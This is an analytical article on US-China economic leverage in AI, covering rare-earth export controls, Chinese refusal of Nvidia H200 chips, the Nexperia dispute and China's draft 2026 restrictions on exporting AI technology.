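Suppose a Dutch company sells a $10 million machine to a factory in Arizona that makes AI processors. The machine contains 50 precision motors from Germany at $4,000 each. The magnets in each motor come from Japan, cost $400 and contain $20 worth of Chinese dysprosium. The prices are invented.

The Chinese refiner already needs a licence to sell the dysprosium to Japan. Under the October rule, it would also have had to give the Japanese magnet maker a declaration that the shipment contained controlled Chinese material. The magnet maker would have calculated that the dysprosium made up 5% of its product's value ($20 of $400), so it would have needed a Chinese licence to ship to Germany and would have passed the declaration on. The German company would have calculated a share of 0.5% for its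 motor and needed a licence too. Both applications would have had to disclose that the goods were for advanced chipmaking equipment, which would have triggered the case-by-case review.

The finished machine contains $1,000 of Chinese dysprosium, or 0.01% of its price. That is well under the threshold, so the Dutch company could probably have shipped it to Arizona without a licence from Beijing. But if one motor had failed a year later, the replacement would have needed a licence. Beijing could have delayed the machine or left it idle by holding up a $4,000 part, even though it would have had little control over the machine itself.

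The yttrium oxide coating inside an etching machine would not have counted towards the 0.1% threshold, because the October notice lists yttrium metal but not the oxide. The simpler April licensing rule does cover the oxide, and in 2026 it caused more trouble over coatings than over magnets.

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the US National Security Council under President Biden, doubted in the interview with Schneider and Ottinger that China could have enforced the rule. If the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC ignored it, Chinese inspectors could hardly visit its factories, and shutting its chips out of China would hurt China more than TSMC. A smaller company would be easier to discipline, since its Chinese supplier could stop delivering. Miller thought the chip industry's stockpiles and small need for rare earths would limit the harm in any case. He expected a magnet shortage to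 make new machines harder to build, but not to stop existing factories.

### The affiliates rule, the tariff threat and the Busan truce

The disputed American rule was the 50% rule, or affiliates rule, of 29 September 2025. Until then, a separately incorporated subsidiary of a company on the Entity List could often keep buying American technology. MOFCOM said the rule affected thousands of Chinese companies. It also complained that the United States had introduced the rule, port fees on Chinese ships and other measures within 20 days of trade talks in Madrid.

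China's matching 50% clause appears to be a direct response to the US rule, as Jones Day noted. The rest of the package probably took longer to prepare. MOFCOM published six detailed announcements only ten days after the US rule, and a week-long national holiday took up most of that time. Swanson and Tobin found no clear evidence of when the work began. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told them that Chinese officials had noticed American efforts to revive rare-earth production and wanted to demonstrate their leverage before Trump met Xi. MOFCOM said it acted because foreign companies had been passing Chinese rare earths to military users.

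Trump responded the next day by threatening an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November, possible controls on "critical software" and the cancellation of the meeting. Stock markets fell sharply, and two days later he posted: "Don’t worry about China, it will all be fine!" His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said he expected the Chinese rule would never take effect.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and MOFCOM suspended all six announcements on 7 November for one year (Howe, *China’s October rare earth exports rise 9% from September*, 2025). In return, the United States reportedly agreed to delay the affiliates rule (Clark Hill, *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls*, 2025). The threatened 100% tariff never came into force. China kept its April licensing requirements, and the United States kept its controls on AI chips. Beijing has since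 extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (Reuters, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*).

### Success or overreach?

On paper, the deal favoured Beijing. China suspended a rule whose extraterritorial clauses had not yet taken effect, in exchange for the suspension of a US rule that Washington had presented as a matter of national security. It also kept the licensing requirements that had already proved effective. Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Swanson and Tobin that China had learned from the American playbook and was in some ways using it better.

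Miller attributes this to China's choice of which industry to target. In Miller's view, the United States would win a contest confined to semiconductors, because Chinese chip factories depend more on imported materials than American ones do. But in April Beijing responded to tariffs by causing a shortage of car parts, and the White House proved very sensitive to it. That sensitivity seems to have lasted. In 2026, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, White House staff said that China was not honouring the truce as Washington understood it, but Trump and other senior officials were reluctant to press China on this.

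One argument that China overreached is that its rule could have affected ordinary manufacturers in every industrial country, whereas the American chip controls apply worldwide but concern advanced technology. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political consultancy, said Beijing had scared the rest of the world by showing how far it would go. The International Energy Agency warned in July 2026 that the full controls could endanger about $6.5 trillion of production a year outside China (Kern, 2026, *Yttrium’s 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen*). That figure is the value of goods that depend on the controlled materials, not a forecast of losses.

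McGuire also thought Beijing had started a dispute it could lose. Washington could require its own licences for every chip at 14 nanometres or below going to China, which would hit phones, computers and Chinese carmakers. Tencent and Alibaba, two of China's largest companies, rely heavily on American technology. Miller doubted that the licensing threat was credible, because the same chips go into smartphones that Americans buy.

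Third countries were alarmed, but they competed for supplies rather than uniting against Beijing. The EU negotiated a "green channel" for faster licences, and Japan asked Washington to lobby on its behalf. The G7 group of rich democracies did pledge in 2026 to depend on no single country for more than 60% of its rare earths by 2030. That pledge also followed the April licences and the pressure on Japan, so the October rule was at most one of its causes.

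China's success was also limited. It won only a temporary suspension of an American restriction that was less than two weeks old when China acted, and no relief from the chip controls of 2022 to 2024, which matter far more to its AI developers. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, wondered when China's rule came out whether Beijing wanted to slow American AI, to collect something it could trade away, or to gain leverage over unrelated issues such as Taiwan (Froman, in *China, the United States, and the AI Race*). The rule's quick suspension best fits the second motive. It also depended on Trump stepping back from a 100% tariff, which Beijing could not have counted on.

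### Shipments in 2026

Magnets have kept flowing, though not to everyone equally. China sent the United States an average of 479 tonnes a month in the first half of 2026, compared with 586 tonnes from 2022 to 2024. These figures leave out magnets inside finished products. The latest monthly data show how differently China's customers fared:

| Destination | August 2026 (tonnes) | September 2026 (tonnes) | Change |
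|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | about 2,040 | 2,454 | +20.5% |
| United States | 512 | 604 | +18% |
| Japan | 212 | 172 | −19% |
| World | about 5,010 | 6,165 | +23% |

The September figures come from *中 희토류 영구자석 수출 EU·미국 늘리고 일본은 19% 감축*, by the South Korean journalist 최, and the rounded August figures are calculated from the changes reported there. The August figures for the United States and Japan come from MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) and China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026).

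Chinese magnet shipments to the United States tend to rise around meetings between the two presidents. In October 2025, the month of the Busan summit, they rose 56% to 656 tonnes, according to UNN's *China's rare earth magnet exports to US hit nine-month high*. They rose again in September 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Washington. Two summits are weak evidence of a deliberate pattern, because monthly orders vary anyway.

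Yttrium is a clearer example. The United States received none from the start of licensing until October 2025, just before the Busan meeting, and deliveries then stopped again. By February 2026 two North American coating companies had paused part of their production, and one was turning away small and foreign customers to keep its remaining stock for engine makers. China shipped 60 tonnes in March, apparently after the White House intervened for a large American company, then nothing in May or June, and 29 tonnes in July. The Jakarta Post interprets this as China deliberately supplying enough metal to avoid a confrontation but too little to end the shortage. Global Times' *China’s Jan-July rare-earth exports fall 10%* (2026) reports Beijing's position that officials approve every compliant civilian application.

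Some rare earths cost far more outside China than inside it. In November yttrium oxide cost about $1.15 million a tonne in Europe and $9,144 in China, according to Argus, a price-reporting agency. Foreign buyers also paid about 20 times the Chinese price for dysprosium and eight times for terbium. This gap gives smugglers a strong motive and lets Chinese manufacturers buy the same inputs for much less than their foreign competitors pay.

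The controls have cost the Chinese industry little so far. From January to October 2026, exports of rare-earth ores, metals and compounds fell by 8.7% in volume but rose by 46% in value, to $584 million, according to ANI's *China's rare earth export value surges 46.4 pc to USD 584.3 million* (2026). In the first half of the year, the state-owned China Rare Earth Group earned 47% more profit on 12% less revenue. Licensing is probably not the only reason for these results.

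There is no sign that the shortages have slowed the training of an American model. The Japanese memory maker Kioxia said in November that its production was unaffected. The closest threat is to suppliers of chipmaking equipment. Japan's Mitsui Kinzoku, which makes yttrium coating material for such machines, said in August that it had none to spare for export to China, so Beijing's controls also hurt Chinese buyers of that material.

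### Building supply outside China

McGuire estimated in October 2025 that a serious political effort could bring substantial rare-earth production online within one to two years, for less than the United States spent on subsidies under its 2022 chip law. A year later, the plans for yttrium look slower. Lynas, an Australian company with a refinery in Malaysia, intends to start producing yttrium in 2028. The French chemicals company Solvay has arranged to buy mixed rare earths from Brazil starting the same year. USA Rare Earth delivered its first yttrium oxide in November 2026, but only as samples from a demonstration plant in Colorado, which one customer is testing. In Japan, Shin-Etsu Chemical plans to spend at least ¥35 billion on a refinery for 16 rare earths, according to 吳 (2026), in *中國稀土管制致釺價暴漲174倍 日本供應鏈急尋解方*.

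As with gallium, investors fear that China will lower its prices. Washington has removed that risk for one company, MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine in California. Under a July 2025 agreement, the Pentagon guarantees the company at least $110 per kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. If the market price is $70, the Pentagon pays the other $40. These two metals make up most of the rare-earth content of an ordinary magnet, but the April licences do not cover them. The guarantee therefore does not directly support dysprosium, terbium or yttrium, where China's position is strongest. Japan was also considering price floors in mid-2026, according to Bloomberg's *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026).

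### Japan after 2010 and in 2026

No country has had longer to prepare than Japan. China restricted rare-earth supplies to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands. The chief economist of Mizuho Research Institute estimates that this cost Japan about 0.9% of its GDP. In response, the Japanese trading company Sojitz began working with Lynas in 2011 to refine Australian ore in Malaysia.

After Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi spoke in November 2025 about defending Taiwan, China restricted exports of dual-use goods to Japan in January 2026 without saying which ones (Chavez 2026, *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*). It tightened the rules twice more in February, targeting large conglomerates, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *الصين تواصل قطع إمدادات المعادن الأرضية عن اليابان*. Japan received no dysprosium or terbium oxide from China from November to May. Chinese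 shipments of yttrium oxide fell to 18 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, from 887 tonnes a year earlier.

Japan's total imports of yttrium oxide fell by about 70% in the same period, to 294 tonnes. That implies roughly 980 tonnes the year before, of which about 90 came from outside China. In 2026 countries other than China supplied about 275 tonnes. Japanese buyers had tripled their imports from these countries within a year, but the increase replaced only about a fifth of the Chinese supply they had lost. Even this may overstate their progress. The head of the mining company Aclara thinks much of the yttrium on the foreign market left China before the controls began, in which case buyers are using up old stock.

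After 14 years of effort, Sojitz imported its first dysprosium and terbium from Malaysia in October 2025. Its president does not expect more supplies of these and similar metals, including yttrium, before the second half of 2027. Japan's search for alternatives reduced its dependence on China for other rare earths, but China's leverage over the supply of some heavy ones has lasted more than 15 years.

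The small size of the market helps explain why. At the late-2024 European price of about $6 per kilogram, all the yttrium oxide Japan imported in nine months would have cost about $6 million, too little for any company to build a refinery. At the 2026 price, the same quantity would cost over $1 billion, so the incentive to build one is now much stronger than at any time since 2010, provided investors expect high prices to last.

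Japanese factories have coped better than these figures suggest, mostly by using their stocks. In more than two-thirds of the nearly 200 corporate filings that mentioned rare earths in May and June, companies said export controls were hurting business or could do so. But companies such as Citizen Watch and Omron reported no significant effect on production. In October Japanese officials and traders warned that yttrium could run out within months, according to Dünya's *Çin kritik metal sevkiyatını kıstı* (2026), but Japan's industry minister denied it.

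The pressure has not changed Japanese policy so far, either. When Bloomberg reported on the dispute in June, Takaichi was still refusing to retract her remarks. Bloomberg judged the measures less severe than those of 2010 and apparently calculated to hurt Japan without provoking the United States. That fits a cautious Chinese government, which can keep up moderate pressure for a long time with little harm to itself but cannot be sure of gaining anything from it.

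The pressure could prolong China's dominance. Japan has the largest rare-earth magnet industry outside China, but its factories still need Chinese dysprosium and terbium to make magnets that work at high temperatures. If they cannot get these metals while Chinese companies continue to export finished magnets, their customers have a reason to switch to Chinese suppliers. Some Japanese carmakers are reportedly considering buying more of their motors and magnets from China.

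## Turning away American AI chips

China can put pressure on the US as a buyer of AI chips, as well as a seller of gallium and rare earths. Since mid-2025, the Chinese government has limited purchases of American chips that Washington was willing to export, mainly Nvidia's H20 and H200. Chinese AI companies wanted both chips, so the limits did most of their harm inside China.

### The H20, from American ban to Chinese refusal

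Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the American performance limits. In April 2025 the US government restricted it anyway, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use, according to Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*. Three months later the government began granting licences. In August it announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if the companies gave it 15% of the proceeds. At the end of that month, Fortune (2025) reported that the government had not yet issued a regulation putting the payment into effect and that Nvidia had sold no H20s to China during the quarter.

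In July, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The regulator asked whether anyone could track the chips or switch them off remotely, and Nvidia denied that anyone could. The worry had some basis, because American lawmakers had proposed requiring location tracking in exported chips, but the regulator published no evidence of a flaw.

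In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the same regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other large firms to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. James reports that the government has also barred foreign AI chips from data centres that receive state funding. That rule does not cover privately funded data centres. For those, officials have relied on private instructions, which they can relax without announcing a change of policy.

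### Washington permits the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China a much stronger chip, the H200. It is still two generations behind Nvidia's latest family, Rubin, as Mathur (2026) notes in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*. In January 2026 BIS stopped refusing such exports by default and began reviewing each application. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, the conditions were that shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States, and that an independent US laboratory had to test the chips.

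The US government collects its 25% through a tariff, so Nvidia brings the chips from TSMC in Taiwan into the United States before sending them to China. This detour made Beijing more suspicious, as Chinese officials reportedly worried that hidden vulnerabilities could be added to the chips while they were in the United States, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

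Nvidia told Chinese customers it hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February, according to HotHardware's *From Ban To Fee*. In January China agreed to import several hundred thousand, Engadget reports, but the buyers pulled back after new guidance from their government. Reuters' sources said unspecified changes on the American side had prompted the guidance. When Trump visited Beijing in May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but none of them had received any.

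Beijing then allowed in small shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 over the summer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, approves every purchase. James adds that most of the chips each company may buy under American licenses must stay outside the mainland.

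### How many H200s arrived

By December 2026 the known deliveries amounted to tens of thousands of chips, a small fraction of what Chinese companies had sought.

| Stage | Number of chips | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Requested in US licence applications | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Approved by Washington | 879,000 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Beijing's reported limit for mainland purchases | fewer than 200,000 | July 2026 |
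| Waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | November 2026 |
| Known deliveries to large internet firms | about 10,000 each | by November 2026 |

The first two figures come from a congressional committee, as reported in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, and include AMD's comparable MI325X chip. The others come from CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, which relies on anonymous sources and an earlier report in The Information. Its sources also said that small quantities had entered China through intermediaries, but did not give a number.

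The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*), so almost the entire stockpile would have had to arrive in less than four months. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. If those sales covered all 600,000 chips, they sold for only $4,000 each. At a more plausible $20,000 each, $2.4 billion would have bought 120,000 chips. Some chips may have reached Hong Kong through distributors whose purchases Nvidia recorded elsewhere, but the stockpile may also be smaller than reported.

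On 17 November, a day after Washington issued a rule against renting advanced chips abroad to Chinese companies, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused delivery even before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

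### Why refuse better chips?

No Chinese official has set out the full reasoning, but analysts and American officials mostly think the aim is to help China's own chip industry. Suppose Alibaba can buy as many Nvidia H200s as it likes. It will order few chips from Huawei, because its engineers have written their software for Nvidia's. Huawei then earns less money for its next design, and fewer programmers find the faults in its software, so its chips remain less attractive the following year. If the government limits H200 purchases, AI companies such as Alibaba have to order from Huawei, and in effect they subsidize its work on better chips.

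US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that Chinese companies were trying to keep their investment focused on domestic suppliers, according to Tech Times. His department had approved the H200 sales, so he had some interest in blaming Beijing for their failure.

Refusing American chips also leaves China less exposed to a future cut-off. Washington restricted the H20 and permitted it again within about three months, and Nvidia's November halt came with no explanation. A company that builds its data centres and software around American chips faces the risk of a cut-off for years.

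Beijing may also be refusing the H200 as a bargaining tactic. Washington treated access to the chip as a concession and charged for it. By declining, Beijing can show that it does not value the concession highly, and hold out for something it wants more. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs to make its own processors, which compete with Nvidia's. But there is no sign that refusing the H200 has won any relief on memory, and Washington also turned down Nvidia's request to sell China the newer Blackwell chips.

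The drawback of turning away American chips is slower AI development now. Chinese model builders repeatedly name limited compute as a main constraint on competing at the frontier, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. If an early lead in AI proves decisive, a strong domestic chip industry in 2030 may come too late to help these developers.

### What Chinese companies give up

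Huawei's latest chips have about as much memory as the H200 but roughly half its processing power.

| | Nvidia H200 | Huawei Ascend 950PR | Huawei Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second (8-bit) | about 2,000 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| Memory | 141 GB | 128 GB | 144 GB |
| Data read from memory per second | 4.8 TB | 1.6 TB | 4.0 TB |
| Planned release | on sale since 2024 | early 2026 | late 2026 |

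These are the manufacturers' own specifications. Huawei announced its figures in September 2025 as plans for 2026, so the finished chips may differ.

A training run that takes 60 days on 10,000 H200s would take about 120 days on 10,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, if both chips run at the same fraction of their peak speed. A developer could use 20,000 Ascend 950s instead, but then more chips would have to exchange results and more of them would break down. Nvidia's software widens the gap because engineers have spent years adapting their training methods to it.

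Running a finished model, called inference, depends more on memory speed. To produce each word or part of a word, the chip has to read the model's parameters. If those fill 100 GB, an H200 can read them 48 times a second and a 950PR only 16 times. Real systems produce far more text than these rates suggest because each read can serve many users at once, but slow memory still limits their output.

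Inference is still easier to move to Chinese chips, because a company can divide users among many separate machines but cannot split up a large training run that way. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute told Global Times that chips from Huawei and its Chinese rival Cambricon could already handle many inference tasks. Open-source software for Huawei's chips also supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro model.

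Volume may be a bigger problem for Huawei than quality. James puts its 2026 output at about 750,000 AI chips, an unconfirmed figure from a leaked transcript. Even if all of them were Ascend 950s, the 600,000 H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong would have about 1.6 times their combined processing power. CSIS's higher projection for 2024 and 2025 may not be comparable, because one earlier Huawei model packages two pieces of silicon together, and some analysts count each piece as a chip.

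### The lithography and memory bottlenecks

Chipmakers print circuits with lithography machines, which shine light through a pattern onto a silicon wafer. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it has never been allowed to sell one to China. Chinese factories use older machines and expose the same layer several times to build up a fine pattern. Every extra exposure takes time and must line up almost perfectly with the last, so the factories make fewer chips and spoil more of them.

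Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, also told Global Times that the best lithography machines remain a bottleneck. China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, raised its monthly capacity by about 10% in the year to September 2026, to the equivalent of 1.12 million eight-inch wafers. That total includes many older and simpler chips, so it is a poor measure of how many AI processors SMIC can make.

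The other bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers stack thin memory chips, connect them with tiny vertical wires and place the stack beside the processor, so that it can read data fast enough to keep running. A defect in one layer can ruin the whole stack, which makes the memory hard to produce cheaply. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of it, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Huawei says it designed the memory for its Ascend 950 series, but it still has to obtain enough for every processor.

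These bottlenecks weaken the case for keeping the H200 out. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, a ban on H200s would not increase the number it sells in the short run. Customers would put more work into Huawei's software and perhaps pay higher prices, but Huawei would not gain any lithography machines or memory. Rhodium Group concludes that China's ability to build data centres on a scale comparable to America's will depend on a fully self-sufficient chip supply chain. Guaranteed customers can help pay for that supply chain, but they cannot shorten the engineering work by much.

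### Planners and AI companies want different things

Chinese companies' purchases suggest that they are not content with domestic chips. At the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on China's unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to CNA. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow, with a combined list price of over $35 billion.

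Much less is known about the argument inside the government. In May a source told Reuters that pressure was growing there to block H200 purchases or vet them strictly, Tech Times reports. The NDRC and the industry ministry did not answer questions about the chips in Hong Kong.

The exemptions look like a compromise. According to The Information, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but should prioritize Chinese processors for inference. This gives AI developers American chips for training, where those chips are hardest to replace, and reserves a large part of the market for Huawei and its rivals. Since the NDRC approves each purchase, it can raise or lower the total as domestic production changes.

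Smuggling has eased the effect of the restrictions. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power has reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. At 700 watts each, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would draw 0.42 gigawatts, less than a third as much. SemiAnalysis did not disclose the number or type of smuggled chips. A separate study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips.

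Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres, which the American rule of 16 November is meant to stop. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". If Washington cuts off China's access to rented and smuggled chips, refusing legal ones will hurt China much more than it did in 2025.

Beijing's refusal has done little damage to American AI. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper sales to China, about 2% of its revenue for the quarter, and its overall revenue had more than doubled in a year. Nvidia has more orders for its newest chips than it can fill, so the refusal might help American developers slightly if it frees factory capacity for them. It also gives Washington little reason to retaliate, since many members of Congress did not want the chips sold to China.

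### The American dispute over dependence

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology, because Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing software for them, and Huawei will have fewer customers. In his view, if Nvidia's chips are unavailable, Chinese rivals get a protected market in which to improve and may later compete with Nvidia abroad. He repeated the case to Congress in December 2026, while accepting that national security requires some limits, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Nvidia has a financial interest in these sales, as Huang once valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion.

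Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects this argument. He wrote in January 2026 that China was determined to build its own chip industry whatever America did, and that selling it chips would only give China a boost during the many years this would take. Anthropic also stands to gain from limits on these sales, because Chinese AI developers with fewer chips are weaker competitors.

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, objected that selling chips to China leaves fewer for American companies. The January rule tried to prevent this by capping exports and protecting American supply. He also called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon links to China's military. The New York Times visited the address of another approved buyer, New Matrix, and found an empty building, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved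 for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*.

There is some evidence for Huang's view. He says Nvidia had about 95% of China's advanced chip market before the controls tightened and has almost none now. Xi was already calling for alternatives to foreign suppliers in 2020, but that policy alone had not displaced Nvidia before then. Jin and colleagues also found that around major American policy announcements, Chinese developers made many more copies of open AI software projects to work on. Weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project in China and by 0.012 in the United States. That is consistent with a move towards technology that Washington cannot withdraw, but it does not prove that the controls caused the move, and developers can copy software without switching chips.

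Beijing's behaviour is a problem for both Huang's and Amodei's arguments. Huang's plan works only if China buys enough chips to become dependent on them, and the Chinese government has prevented that twice. But if the sales had no downside for China, as Amodei's argument implies, Beijing would have little reason to turn most of them away. The most likely explanation is that H200s would help Chinese AI developers but hurt Chinese chipmakers. Beijing is using quotas to try to help the developers while avoiding most of the harm to the chipmakers.

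Beijing can admit the chips in Hong Kong whenever it likes, but it may not be able to get more, because further supplies depend on Nvidia and Washington. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of endangering national security for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If Congress bans the sales, China's AI companies will lose even the small quota their government had allowed them.

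## Withholding Chinese chips and AI technology

China also exports chips, mostly old and simple ones, and in October 2025 it stopped Nexperia's products from leaving the country. Nexperia, which is based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes diodes, transistors and basic logic chips that often cost a few cents each. On 30 September the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 emergency law to take the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. He said he feared that Europe would lose the company's technology and production. Soon afterwards an Amsterdam court suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as Nexperia's chief executive.

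The United States was also involved. Wingtech had been on the Entity List since December 2024, and the 50% rule, announced a day before the Dutch order, extended the same restrictions to Nexperia. Court documents show that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to get an exemption. Karremans denied acting under American pressure.

On 4 October MOFCOM barred Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting finished parts. Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Europe but sends about 70% of its output to Dongguan, in southern China, where workers cut, package and test the chips. By late October Honda had halted a plant in Mexico and reduced output in the United States and Canada, and European carmakers were warning of stoppages. On 1 November, two days after Trump and Xi met in Busan, MOFCOM offered exemptions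 for exports that met its conditions, and some shipments for civilian use soon resumed. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November.

The release was only partial. Nexperia's Dutch managers had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in late October in a dispute over payment and control, and the European and Chinese halves of the company kept quarrelling after their governments had eased their measures. The Chinese factory depended on European wafers as much as European customers depended on its packaging. Beijing got the Dutch order suspended in less than seven weeks, but it did not get Zhang reinstated.

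Older chips give Beijing leverage over Western governments that worry about factory jobs, much as rare-earth magnets do, but little direct influence over who trains the best AI model. Servers use the same kinds of parts as cars in their power supplies and circuit boards, and a missing five-cent diode can hold up either. The damage from a shortage depends on how quickly a buyer can switch suppliers. Carmakers were vulnerable because they kept small stocks and had to check that any replacement would withstand years of heat and vibration. Server makers need far fewer parts in total, face less demanding tests and can outbid most other customers. Existing data centres would also keep running through a shortage, though repairs could be held up.

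### A draft list of 40 technologies

A year after the Nexperia dispute, China's government moved to restrict exports of AI technology. Since 2001, MOFCOM and the science ministry have kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not freely export. On 16 October 2026, they proposed 40 additions to it in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), known in English as Announcement 48. Of these, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine.

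Chinese companies may not export a prohibited technology, and they need a licence to export a restricted one. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), counts six prohibited and 17 restricted AI entries in China's technology export catalogue. The controls would apply to the technology, not to products made with it. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the controls are based on China's foreign-trade law and technology-trade regulations, which are separate from its dual-use regime. The extraterritorial powers that Beijing invoked for rare earths in October 2025 therefore do not automatically apply.

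The prohibited AI entries are narrow. They cover:

- tools that use AI to write malicious code and alter it to escape detection, if they could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems;
- models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service;
- AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools, if their main purpose is to work in those same sensitive systems;
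- certain systems for detecting AI-generated media that protect China's cross-border data.

American companies were unlikely to buy much of this. The restricted entries matter more commercially and include the largest models, other capable agents, chip design, software for running big computing clusters, and AI that finds security flaws in programs. Some entries, such as voice identification and translation between Chinese and the languages of China's ethnic minorities, are harder to connect with a contest over frontier AI.

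### When a large model would need a licence

Two separate restricted entries could apply to a large model, one based on its training data and the other on its size or ability. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, combines them into a single test, but the law firms that analysed the draft treat them as separate.

The data entry covers models trained on "important data" and then offered as a service, so exporting a model can require a licence even if the data stays in China. China's internet regulator defines important data as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exclusions. The first applies when the important data is lawfully available to the public. The second applies when it makes up no more than 0.1% of the training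 data, provided the developer takes security measures, the model does not reproduce the data and the data has not substantially improved its ability to develop core technology in the field. If officials measured the share in tokens, the word fragments that models process, a developer using 40 trillion tokens could include up to 40 billion tokens of important data.

The other entry covers a model's weights, important checkpoints (saved versions from during training), source code and training methods. It applies if the model meets any one of three conditions:

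1. The developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
2. It has at least two trillion parameters.
3. It ranks in the global top ten on certain public evaluations at the time of export.

ChinaTalk (2026) traces the compute threshold of 10²⁶ calculations to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and California uses the same figure in its AI safety law. No released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October 2026. The largest were at roughly 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H200s running at 40% of their peak speed would need about 145 days to reach the threshold, and the same number of Huawei's Ascend 950s would need about twice as long.

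Chinese developers reach the parameter threshold much sooner, because many use a design called mixture of experts. Such a model has many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each token. As a rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per active parameter per token:

training calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has, as its name indicates, 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion tokens to train its Qwen3 models in 2025. If it used the same amount for this model, training took 6 × 95 billion × 36 trillion, or about 2 × 10²⁵, calculations. The model would then be far below the compute threshold but easily above the parameter threshold. ChinaTalk found only four Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3, but expects the next releases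 from several other laboratories to exceed that size too. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion parameters.

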